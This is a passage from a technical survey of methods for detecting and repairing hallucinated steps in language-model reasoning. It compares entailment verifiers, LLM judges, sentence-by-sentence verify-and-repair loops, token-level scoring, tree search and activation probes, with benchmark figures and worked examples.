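| 2. Eleven withdrew | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Supported, restates B |
| 3. 220 remained | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.88 | Supported, by a subtraction across A and B |
| 4. Mostly side effects | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Not decidable |

When the verifier reads one passage at a time, step 3 scores 0.11 and fails, as does step 4. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would pass step 3, but it would also pass step 4. The verifier needs both passages in one input. Tang and colleagues mention this option but didn't need it for any dataset they studied, so a good score on their benchmark isn't evidence that a checker can handle step 3.

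Joining passages takes much more computation as their number grows, since 20 passages make 190 pairs. Less is needed if the verifier gets steps 1 and 2 as premises once they have passed. "231 enrolled" and "eleven withdrew" then support the 220 in step 3 without further search. But if the verifier wrongly accepted step 1, the error would carry over to step 3.

### Small classifiers and large judges

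The open version of HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model from the company Vectara, has only 110 million parameters. Vectara uses HHEM to rank language models by how often their summaries hallucinate, and other developers use its scores as a training reward. The *MiniCheck* models have between 355 million and 7 billion parameters. Developers can instead use a large general model as a judge by describing the task to it and asking for a verdict.

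Comparisons of checkers usually report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Random guessing scores about 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a checker that accepted every claim would get 92% on one widely used dataset.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of verifier on four sets of summaries. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara. The table gives average balanced accuracy in percent. For the large judges, it shows the better result from two prompts for whole summaries.

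| Verifier | Parameters | Summary split into claims | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-L | 355 million | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | undisclosed | 72.1 | 76.2 |

The two smallest models did better with split summaries and the larger ones with whole summaries, although the larger models' prompts also differed between the two columns. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise notes that the benefit of splitting varies with the length of the text and the strength of the verifier.

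By November 2026, the gap between small and large models had narrowed. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the standings on LLM-AggreFact, which now has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. The five best published systems scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five are "decision models", which return a choice and a probability instead of text, and the three with disclosed sizes have 27 billion parameters. A version with 9 billion parameters scored 77.8%. Differences of a point mean little, because one system's margin of error was about a point either way.

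Progress since 2024 has been modest. GPT-4 scored 75.3% on the ten datasets the benchmark had then. On one of them, ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2%, and the six leading systems of November 2026 scored 59.0% to 60.6%. All of these ExpertQA scores are close to what guessing would achieve, so the dataset's labels may be part of the problem.

Judges with similar average accuracy can also make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial decision model, with GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and Jev cost 187 times less, at about five cents per thousand claims. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted only 14%. That difference matters more than the similar balanced accuracy if the check is meant to stop hallucinations. More reasoning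 effort raised GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy only to 74.1%, though the model was prompted to give just the verdict.

A language model can also split the text into pieces and leave a small classifier to decide whether each piece is supported. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing numbers of errors in answers and measured how closely the scores fell in response. When the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 split the text and an entailment classifier assessed the pieces, the correlation was −0.82, where −1 would be perfect. When the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 acted as the judge, the correlation was −0.63. The comparison is uneven because the two Gemma models differ in size, but language models acting as judges generally did worse than the other methods in the study.

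Published scores do not always carry over to a new installation. Tang and colleagues report 85.2% for their best model on LFQA, a set of long answers. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) reports 55.6% for a *MiniCheck* model on a sample of the same dataset, using a different accuracy measure. Do Rosario and Atef dropped the model from their comparison because their version scored far too low and they couldn't tell whether the model or their code was at fault. Anyone installing a verifier should first try to reproduce a published result with it.

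### Making the verifier find its evidence

Eliav and colleagues tried to improve the judge's reasoning through instructions alone. Their method, CLATTER, has the judge split the claim into parts, search the source for a sentence that supports or contradicts each part, label each part as supported, contradicted or neutral, and accept the claim only if every part is supported. For "Eleven withdrew, mostly because of side effects", the judge should match the number to passage B, find nothing that supports or contradicts the reason, and reject the whole claim.

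The researchers added these instructions one at a time and tested eight models on 100 claims from each of three datasets. Averaging the three results gives:

| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict | 74.1% |
| Also split the claim | 73.3% |
| Also separate "contradicted" from "neutral" | 75.0% |
| Also find evidence for each part | 76.4% |

Looking for evidence helped, but splitting alone did not. A manual reading of the reasoning, covering only 40 claims, is consistent with this. DeepSeek-R1 handled the evidence correctly for 72% of the parts without the instructions and for 97% with them.

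In the full experiment, accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 points for the four reasoning models and by about half as much for four models without built-in reasoning, all of which got worse at checking summaries. Among the reasoning models, the two that started out weaker gained more than 5 points each, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1, so the strongest judges of late 2026 may benefit little.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RLSeek*, used training instead. Their main test was RAGTruth, a collection of model-written summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data in which people marked the exact words that the source does not support. The annotators had to quote the relevant evidence for each mark, but Huang and colleagues noticed that automatic detectors often did not. They compared a detector's complete failures, where none of its marks overlapped the correct ones, with its other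 predictions. On all three tasks, the share of reasoning traces that contained no quotations from the source was about 20 percentage points higher among the failures.

This is only an association, since a hard example could cause both the missing quotation and the wrong verdict. The training experiment is a better test. The researchers required a quotation at every step of the detector's reasoning and calculated the reward as

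reward = F1 − penalty

F1 measures the overlap between the words the detector marks and those the annotators marked. The penalty is 0.5 if any step lacks a quotation. Otherwise it is the average share of each quotation that falls outside its longest exact match with the source. If the detector quotes passage B as "twelve participants withdrew before week 8", 36 of the 42 characters match, so the penalty is only 0.14. The method strongly discourages missing quotations and loose paraphrases, but only weakly discourages a single wrong number.

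The table compares three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. NewsSum is the researchers' own set of news summaries. "Words" is the F1 for marking the right words, and "response" is the F1 for deciding whether a response contains any hallucination.

| Training | RAGTruth, words | RAGTruth, response | NewsSum, words | NewsSum, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
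| Reward for correct marks | 54.4 | 79.9 | 53.4 | 83.9 |
| The same, with less weight on clean responses | 56.1 | 80.7 | 53.5 | 85.5 |
| RLSeek | 57.5 | 82.6 | 55.0 | 86.2 |

The word-level scores look low partly because the measure is strict. If the annotators marked "because of side effects" in step 4 and the detector marked the whole sentence, the detector would score only 0.60. A step checker mostly has to detect whether a sentence contains an error, so the response-level scores are more relevant.

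Without the penalty, the word-level score on RAGTruth fell from 57.5 to 54.9, about the same as after ordinary training, and only about 55% of the quoted text matched the source. The gain therefore depends on enforcing exact quotation. Just asking for quotations raised the scores of GPT-5 and o3 by about one point, to 43.2 and 52.1. GPT-5 found 74% of the text that the annotators had marked, but they had marked only 31% of the text it flagged.

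RLSeek's detector missed 18% of the responses with hallucinations and wrongly flagged 9% of those without. If most steps are sound, flagging 9% of the sound ones could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

### Recurring errors and their remedies

Numbers can lead a checker to accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, added a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Supported claims were far more common, so each figure was about 0.5% of its group, and the benefit and harm roughly cancelled out. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often rejected claims because of rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow it. For sums and differences,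 it is best to use a program that repeats the calculation written in the step.

A single negating word can reverse a verdict. If passage B also contained "No withdrawals were due to side effects", it would share more words with step 4, but the correct verdict would change from "not decidable" to "contradicted". CLATTER's separate label for contradictions makes the judge look for such sentences. Adding this label raised accuracy by 1.7 points over splitting alone, but that figure covers all kinds of claims, not just those involving negation. A builder can test how a verifier handles negation by inserting "not" into supported steps and checking whether the verdict changes.

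Long documents are harder too. One of the models inside GauntletScore, working alone, scored 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, though the mix of datasets also differed. For summaries of news articles, the full system checked one sentence of the summary at a time and caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for the single model. Step checkers already work sentence by sentence, so they get this benefit too. On a sample, a stronger general model did nearly as well reading the whole summary at once, scoring 75.0% against 77.1%.

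Some verifiers reject valid inferences because no single sentence states them. Tang and colleagues addressed this with artificial training data. For some examples, GPT-4 took a fact and wrote two sentences that support it only together, then wrote one document containing both sentences and another missing one of them. For the rest, GPT-4 drew claims from human-written documents, and the researchers paired these claims with parts of those documents, often with a sentence removed. A classifier trained on 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them artificial, scored 74.7%, compared with 61.4% for the same base model trained on 163,000 ordinary entailment examples. The method covers combining sentences within one document, which is the situation in step 1 but not in step 3.

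Stricter checking can lead a system to reject claims that the sources support. GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while one of its component models accepted 88% on its own. AI agents reviewed a small sample of the errors and found that the system had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or objected to trivial missing details.

The hardest errors to catch are those that the writer and the verifier are both prone to. A model fills a gap with "side effects" because the phrase is plausible, and a judge trained on similar text may accept it for the same reason. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, a judge that is given nine other summaries of the same article, with human annotations, before it gives a verdict. With o3-mini, it reached 84.0% on a difficult dataset where no verifier without such examples exceeded 68.8%. But it still accepted 50 of 84 summaries whose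 additions were true but absent from the article.

Using the same model as writer and judge can still catch many errors, as the snowballing experiment showed. The usual precaution is to use a judge from another family of models. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation* added Llama 3.3 to a Qwen judge for this reason, and 16% of the claims lacked confirmation from at least one of the two judges. That figure doesn't show how many errors a second Qwen model would have missed. The FACTS Grounding benchmark originally combined judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) replaced them with judges chosen by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported responses.

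Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. The rates that Do Rosario and Atef report imply that Jev was wrong on 100 of the 495 claims, GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 107, and both were wrong on 66. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 22. Some of the 66 may be mistakes in the human labels, but the overlap suggests that a second judge can correct only about a third of the first one's errors, even if the system always picks the right judge when the two disagree.

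Having several judges vote does not solve this. When Tamber and colleagues had four FaithJudge models vote, the vote scored 80.2%, while o3-mini alone scored 84.0%. GauntletScore combines three models from different providers and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0% and its strictest model alone scored 79.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The combination accepted more of the supported claims than that model did but caught fewer of the unsupported ones. A step checker may make better use of a second judge by searching again whenever the two disagree.

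## Checking and repairing each sentence before the next is written

If a checker only flags an unsupported sentence, the sentence stays in the text and the model can still build on it. To prevent this, a system can pause the model after each sentence, repair the sentence if it fails the check, and let the model continue from the repaired text.

### The loop

Most systems of this kind follow some version of this procedure:

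1. The writer produces one sentence and pauses.
2. The verifier compares each claim in the sentence with the documents and with the steps that have already passed.
3. If every claim has support, the program keeps the sentence.
4. If a passage contradicts a claim, a repairer, which may or may not be the same model as the writer, corrects the claim from that passage. If no passage settles the claim, the program searches again and the repairer rewrites the sentence from what it finds.
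5. The verifier checks the new version. If it still fails after a fixed number of rounds, the program deletes the sentence, flags it as unsupported or abstains from answering.
6. The program replaces the original sentence with the accepted one, and the writer continues from there.

Suppose the model in the trial example writes "Twenty-one withdrew before week 8". The verifier finds that this contradicts passage B, the repairer changes the number to eleven, and the writer then subtracts 11 from 231 and gets 220. If the text were checked only at the end, the writer would already have subtracted 21 and gotten 210, so the check would find two wrong numbers and the repairer would have to trace the second to the first.

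In step 4, a second search finds no reason for the withdrawals, so the program deletes the sentence. This does no harm if the user asked how many people remained, but if the user asked why people left, it removes the whole answer. In that case, the system should say that the documents give no reason.

A sentence is a convenient unit because half a sentence often makes no checkable claim. Earlier checks are still possible with PrefixNLI, mentioned in *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026), which trains entailment models on unfinished answers so that they can give feedback during writing. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, notes that waiting for a complete draft reveals more of the relationships that can guide a new search, but the draft also contains more unsupported assumptions.

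### EVER, an early version

Kang and colleagues built their 2023 method, EVER, around this loop. After each sentence, the model lists the concepts that could be wrong, such as dates, numbers, jobs and places, leaving out the subject of the text and anything subjective, and writes a yes-or-no question about each one. If a sentence called someone an artistic gymnast born on 2 November 1998, the questions would be whether that person is an artistic gymnast and whether the birth date is right. The questions cannot contain pronouns, so each makes sense on its own.

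In EVER, the model answers each question with "True", "False" or "Not Enough Information" and must give its reasoning first. It uses either Google search results or, in a version called self-query, only its own memory. If the verdict is "False", the model corrects the error using the evidence. If it is "Not Enough Information", the model rewrites the whole sentence, with feedback on which part lacked evidence. If a second check still finds no evidence, EVER adds the warning "not sure" in a long text and declines to answer a short question.

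One round of repair was usually enough. FActScore is the percentage of individual facts in a text that a fact-checking system finds supported. GPT-3.5 Turbo's biographies scored 94.5 after one round, 94.7 after two, 95.2 after three and 93.8 after four. Because FActScore counts only the facts that remain, a repairer can raise it by deleting doubtful claims as well as by correcting them.

These scores overstate the reliability of the "Not Enough Information" verdict. When people reviewed 300 examples, they found that the evidence lacked the needed information in 65% of them. Another 15% required a further inference from relevant evidence, 9% were matters of opinion, and in 11% the evidence did settle the question. EVER may therefore have rewritten some sentences that its evidence supported. This would probably happen more often in a reasoning trace, where steps like "So 220 remained" are meant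 to be inferences.

### Retrieval or timing?

The best evidence for EVER is its score of 76.9 with Llama 2 7B, compared with 37.8 for RARR, which searches for evidence and edits the text after the draft is complete. Both methods used Google, but the other results for the same biographies suggest that something other than early checking explains the gap.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
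| No documents and no checks | 36.8 | 71.8 |
| Sentence checks from the model's own memory | 46.7 | 75.2 |
| Search and editing after the draft (RARR) | 37.8 | 74.3 |
| Search during sentence checks | 76.9 | 94.5 |
| Search before writing, no checks | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| Search before writing and during sentence checks | 86.4 | 95.8 |

Llama 2 7B scored 79.4 when it received search results before writing, with no checks. Access to documents is therefore enough to account for the whole rise from 36.8 to 76.9. RARR also had access to documents but improved the draft by only one point. It is designed to preserve the original text, which is a poor strategy when nearly two-thirds of the facts are wrong. A post-hoc editor with more freedom to rewrite would have been a fairer comparison.

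Adding EVER to ordinary retrieval raised the score by 7.0 points for Llama 2 7B and 3.1 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These gains are better evidence that the checks help, but they don't show whether it helps to check each sentence before writing the next, because nobody ran the same checks on the finished text.

The closest comparison between checking each sentence and checking the whole answer at the end used the older Llama 65B without any documents. The model scored 55.9 unchecked, 71.4 with Chain-of-Verification and 72.9 with EVER. Chain-of-Verification has the model draft the whole answer, generate questions about it and then revise it. Checking only at the end therefore produced 15.5 points of EVER's 17-point gain, so the timing of the checks accounts for at most 1.5 points. Even that difference is uncertain, because Kang and colleagues took the Chain-of-Verification figures from that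 method's own paper.

EVER's lead was also small on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. EVER gave exactly the right answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC, which corrects the reasoning chain as a whole. CRITIC's figure again came from another paper.

### Repairing a sentence or the whole answer

Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, made a more controlled comparison between their method, Streaming-VR, and an alternative, Full-VR. In Streaming-VR, a small verifier judges each sentence given the ones before it. If a sentence fails, a second model rewrites only that sentence. Full-VR uses the same verdicts but rewrites the entire answer if any sentence fails.

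The table gives results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers. The score combines similarity to a reference answer with a measure of whether the text contains the expected facts. Throughout, Mistral 7B verified the sentences and GPT-4o repaired them.

| Writer | Documents | No repair | Failed sentences rewritten | Whole answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 26.4 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
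| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.4 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | None | 35.7 | 32.2 | 32.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Five passages | 33.7 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Five passages | 34.1 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | Five passages | 36.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |

The two kinds of repair worked about equally well, but rewriting single sentences required generating less text. For Mistral 7B without documents, the repairer wrote an average of 68.6 tokens per answer instead of 113.6.

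However, the equal scores don't show that the timing of a check doesn't matter. Ko and colleagues had each model write its full answer first, then gave the verifier one sentence at a time. The repairer saw the corrected earlier sentences, but the writer never did. The experiment therefore left out the last stage of the loop, which is supposed to stop errors from spreading. In one repaired answer about the television series *Foyle's War*, the statement that Sam marries Adam Wainwright appears twice, probably because each new sentence replaced one from the old draft.

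The paper also reports that about 37.6% of answers contained errors caused by earlier ones, which seems to support early checking. But this figure averages 26.3% on ASQA and 48.9% on a second dataset, QuoteSum, and both percentages cover only answers that the verifier had already judged wrong. The paper calls these answers "derailed," meaning that every sentence from the first false one to the end was false. Snowballing would produce this pattern, but so would a question on which the model had no information. As worded, the definition even includes an answer whose only false sentence is the last.

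### When a weak verifier corrects a strong writer

GPT-4o scored lower after repair, even though it also made the repairs. Without documents, its score fell from 35.7 to about 32. Most of the loss was in the expected facts, where sentence repair lowered the score from 34.8 to 29.4.

The verifier is the likely cause. Ko and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on correct sentences and on versions to which GPT-4o had added false information. The trained model correctly classified 86.8% of test sentences of this kind, but the mistakes models make on their own may be harder to recognise. According to the method's formula, the verifier reads only the answer and no documents, so this 7-billion-parameter model had to judge GPT-4o's claims from memory. It may have rejected facts it had not learned.

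The amount of rewriting supports the same conclusion. With five passages, GPT-4o's answers averaged 60.2 tokens, and the sentence repairs averaged 62.7 tokens per answer. Unless the new sentences were much longer than the ones they replaced, the verifier must have rejected most of the text.

Even a fairly accurate verifier can do harm if the writer makes few mistakes. Let e be the share of sentences that are wrong, c the share of wrong sentences that the verifier catches, and f the share of good sentences that it rejects. Let r be the chance that a repair fixes a wrong sentence, and d the chance that it spoils a good one. The loop reduces the number of wrong sentences only if

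e × c × r > (1 − e) × f × d

Suppose the verifier flags 87% of wrong sentences and 13% of correct ones, and that revision fixes 60% of the wrong sentences flagged and spoils 20% of the correct ones. If 30 of every 100 sentences are wrong, the loop fixes about 16 and spoils about two. If only three are wrong, it fixes about 1.6 and spoils about 2.5, so the text gets worse. With these invented numbers, the loop helps only if more than about 4.7% of the writer's sentences are wrong. Upgrading the writer but keeping the old verifier can therefore make a useful check harmful.

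Source checking reduces this problem because the verifier only has to read the passage correctly, even if it knows no more than the writer. A builder can reduce f by requiring the verifier to quote a contradicting passage before it orders a correction, and can reduce d by letting the repairer return the sentence unchanged.

The choice of repairer affected the score more than the choice of verifier. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote without documents and Mistral 7B verified, the score rose from 28.4 to 28.6 with Mistral as the repairer, to 28.8 with Llama and to 32.2 with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o still repairing but Llama verifying, the score was 31.6. When the writer had five passages, repairs by Mistral or Llama made the answers worse.

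The gains may have come mainly from letting GPT-4o write part of the answer. All three writers reached about 32 without documents, while GPT-4o scored 35.7 when it answered alone. Someone with access to GPT-4o would have got better answers by asking it directly, though this would have used about 100 GPT-4o tokens per answer instead of 62 to 69.

Using one model to write, verify and repair has given mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell slightly when it did all three, from 28.4 to 28.2 without documents and from 34.1 to 33.7 with them, but EVER's self-query version raised Llama 2 7B's score from 36.8 to 46.7. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that a model is badly placed to correct its own errors because it verifies and corrects with the same internal representations that produced them. EVER's separate questions may help with claims the model would reject if it saw them alone, as in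 the snowballing experiment, but they cannot supply facts the model never learned.

### Checks below the sentence

A model may name the wrong person or give the wrong number before it finishes a sentence. Huang points out that adjusting the words that follow can then produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person. To fix the error, the system would have to go back to before the name appeared. Some methods therefore act on single tokens. *Look Before You Leap* describes one, DSVD, which returns to an earlier point when it detects a wrong token.

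Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, score every candidate token before the model adds it to the text:

score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability

Similarity measures how close the model's internal state for the candidate is to the average state for the tokens accepted so far. Probability is the model's usual estimate of how likely the candidate is to be the next token. Token-Guard rejects candidates that score below 0.4.

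The method then groups the accepted tokens into segments and scores each segment on its tokens, the smoothness of the transitions between them and its similarity to the input. It keeps segments that score above 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. In segments that score in between, it rewrites the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times. Finally, it assembles segments into chains of reasoning and scores the chains. If no chain is good enough after two attempts, it returns "cannot answer".

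Neither the token score nor the segment score measures whether a passage supports a claim. In step 4, the word "side" fits the topic and is a likely continuation. With a similarity of 0.7 and a probability of 0.5, it would score 0.62 and pass, while a correct but unexpected word with a similarity of 0.45 and a probability of 0.2 would score 0.35 and fail. These two scores may catch words that are out of place, but a plausible invention almost by definition fits its context. The score for a whole chain uses a comparison with relevant knowledge sources, but only to weight the segments.

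The reported gains are nevertheless large. On seven datasets, Token-Guard raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 28.3 to 51.0. Guided decoding, the best competing method, scored 34.7. In one example, the source passage is a football report in which Frank Gore rushed for 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. The question was how many yards Gore scored. Token-Guard answered 61, while the other methods answered 148 or that the passage did not provide enough information.

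Part of Token-Guard's gain comes from its prompts, which include instructions to rely on the input and to answer in a set format, which affects word overlap. When Zhu and colleagues removed one component at a time on two of the datasets, the average fell from 56.2 to 37.3 without token scores and to 43.9 without the special prompts. Guided decoding averaged 39.1 on the same datasets, so removing the prompts cuts Token-Guard's lead from 17 points to 5. Results also varied with model size. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on RAGTruth, Token-Guard scored 15.7, while ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 32.7.

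Token-Guard also keeps later segments when it repairs an earlier one, and it may reorder segments. Both could cause errors in a reasoning trace. For example, if the method changed "twenty-one" to "eleven" but kept the next segment, the answer would still be 210.

### Looking ahead before choosing a word

*HalluCana* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024) has the model generate several possible continuations before settling on one. The method estimates whether a statement is true by probing the model's internal activations, without using any documents.

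The first probe runs before any writing and can trigger a refusal. During writing, the method detects points where the next token is uncertain. In a sentence about King Charles's birthplace, "Buckingham" is such a point, but "Palace" is not, because it is almost certain to follow "Buckingham". At each uncertain point, the model extends each of its three most likely next tokens into an eight-token continuation, and a second probe scores the results. The method rejects continuations with very low scores and chooses among the rest by combining the probe's score with the model's own. If it rejects all three, it ends the sentence with a full stop.

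Li and colleagues tested this on 500 biographies by Falcon-7B, a weak model even at the time. They also tested SelfCheckGPT, which compares a finished answer with several other answers from the same model.

| When the check happens | FActScore | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 25.4 | 100% |
| Before writing | 30.3 | 71.7% |
| During writing | 30.9 | 75.4% |
| Before and during writing | 36.0 | 56.3% |
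| After writing (SelfCheckGPT) | 32.6 | 66.9% |

Checking before the first word worked almost as well as checking during writing. Much of the benefit therefore came from refusing requests about people the model knew little about. With both checks, the model scored highest but answered the fewest requests. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that, per 100 requests, the unchecked model wrote 390 supported facts and 1,130 unsupported ones, while the model with both checks wrote 290 supported and 520 unsupported.

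The same paper has the clearest evidence that more frequent checking can be worse. On a smaller development set, the researchers ran the second probe at every token instead of only at uncertain points. The FActScore rose from 33.7 to 36.4, but the share of requests answered fell from 48.6% to 16.4%, and each answer contained about four fewer facts. Running a noisy probe at every token gives it many more chances to veto good text. Without the veto, the model answered more requests, but the FActScore fell to 25.3.

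### Searching through possible sentences

A system can also generate several versions of the next sentence and compare the answers they lead to. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HaluSearch, which does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node in the tree is a sentence. In each round, the program selects a promising node, generates ten possible next sentences, completes the answer five times from each, and has a reward model score the completed answers. The average score for each new sentence becomes its value and updates the values of the sentences before it.

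To decide which node to extend, the program adds a bonus for sentences that it has rarely visited:

priority = V + 0.4 × √(ln N / n)

V is the sentence's value, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to the sentence before it. If N is 10, a sentence with a value of 0.8 and eight visits has a priority of about 1.01, while one with a value of 0.6 and two visits has a priority of about 1.03. The program explores the second because its value is based on only two visits and may be low by chance.

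Search avoids repair's problem of fitting a corrected sentence into an old draft, because each continuation starts from the sentence the program has chosen. However, HaluSearch uses no source text. Its reward model scores answers using only what it has learned, so the method can bring out facts the models have learned but cannot check whether passage B gives a reason for the withdrawals. To check sources, it would need a reward that compares each sentence with the documents.

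The natural comparison for tree search is best-of-20, in which the model writes 20 complete answers and the reward model chooses one. Llama-3.1-8B answered 35.6% of HaluEval questions correctly without help. With GPT-4 as the reward model, it answered 37.8% correctly using best-of-20 and 45.4% using tree search. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 24.5%, 43.5% and 47.5%. Tree search also scored higher than best-of-20 on the other four datasets.

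These results favour scoring sentence by sentence, but that method could examine up to 1,000 completed answers, 50 times as many as best-of-20. Each round produced up to 50 answers, with five completions for each of ten sentences, and the search could run for 20 rounds. A fair test would compare it with best-of-1,000 or give both methods the same total number of tokens.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to decide when the search is worthwhile. On HaluEval, with a reward model trained from Llama, full search reached 42.6% accuracy and took 53.3 seconds per question. Searching only where the risk of hallucination seemed very high reduced the time to 25.4 seconds and accuracy to 37.6%.

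### A test of timing from 2026

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) came closest to changing only when the check happens. They built a chain of four AI agents to write financial reports. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the report, and the fourth reviews it without seeing the filings. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output. For example, they changed Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion, and the next agent calculated an increase from the false figure.

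A simple program compared the numbers with reference values, either after the last agent or after every agent. When it checked after every agent, it passed notes about the errors to the next one.

| Check | Planted errors surviving | Reports without planted errors | Quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| After every agent | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

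The experiment does not establish Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. Since that check changed nothing, the near-identical results in the first two rows are to be expected.

An earlier experiment in the same paper gives some idea of what a final repair could have achieved. In a similar chain built on a different model, a number-matching program recognised 91.9% of the planted errors after the first agent and 67.1% after the last. If a repairer had fixed every error the program recognised at the end, at most a third would have survived. That is still more than the 16.2% that survived early checking, but the advantage of early checking would be about 17 points instead of 42. A GPT-4o judge without access to the filings showed a similar decline, from 72.0% to 50.9%,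 so errors seem to become harder to find as later text builds on them.

The program raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions, but in 87 of them the next agent removed the wrong number without using the correction, which left a gap in the report. These gaps probably explain much of the lower quality score. A reasoning system can avoid the problem by inserting the corrected sentence into the text instead of sending the writer a note.

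A better test would give both arms the same verifier, repairer and number of tokens, and let both make repairs. In the early arm, which repairs each sentence before the next is written, the model would continue from the corrected text. Huang stresses matching the budget because a method that can revisit an error has chances to correct it that a single pass lacks. No 2026 study seems to have run this test on reasoning traces.

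For now, the results by agent are the best guide to where a limited number of checks should go. The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. The design favours the first check because every error was planted just before it. Still, a number is easiest to compare with its source before anyone calculates with it. In the trial example, that would mean checking steps 1 and 2 before the model subtracts.

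## Detecting drift from signals inside the model

A verifier takes time on every step it checks, so a builder who can check only some steps has to choose which ones. One way to choose is to use numbers the model already computes as it writes. A small classifier called a probe can turn these numbers into a hallucination score for each token with almost no extra computation.

### From activations to a score

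A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each list has 8,192 numbers. A token's activations also reflect earlier text, including any passages in the prompt, because the layers combine information from all the preceding tokens.

A linear probe takes the list h from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

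p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A sum of −2.2 gives a score of 0.10, and a sum of 1.4 gives 0.80. To train the probe, researchers take text with the hallucinated tokens marked and adjust w and b, but not the language model, until those tokens tend to score high and the rest low.

A high score means that the text resembles past fabrications. The probe does not compare the step with passage B, so the score cannot show whether to correct the step or delete it. The probe can also miss a fabrication that the model produces with confidence. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training data cause confident errors that standard detectors miss. Step 4 of the trial could be such an error.

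Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be more complex than a linear one. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks detect hallucinated entities better than linear probes do. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared a simple linear classifier with twelve alternatives and found no real advantage in the complex ones. Almost all of the signal lay along a single direction in the activations, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Their data paired hallucinated examples with correct ones, which is a more controlled setting than ordinary text, but a linear probe is still the sensible one to try first.

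### Probes for invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find fabricated entities, such as names, dates, numbers and citations. An entity has a clear first and last token, so a probe can score it as soon as it appears.

The researchers had models write long answers to factual questions about people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels counted as hallucinated. Labelling one answer cost about $0.70.

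In a phrase such as "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, so it would be a mistake to train the probe to give every token a high score. Obeso and colleagues combined two kinds of training error:

loss = (1 − ω) × (weighted error over all tokens) + ω × (error of the highest score in each entity)

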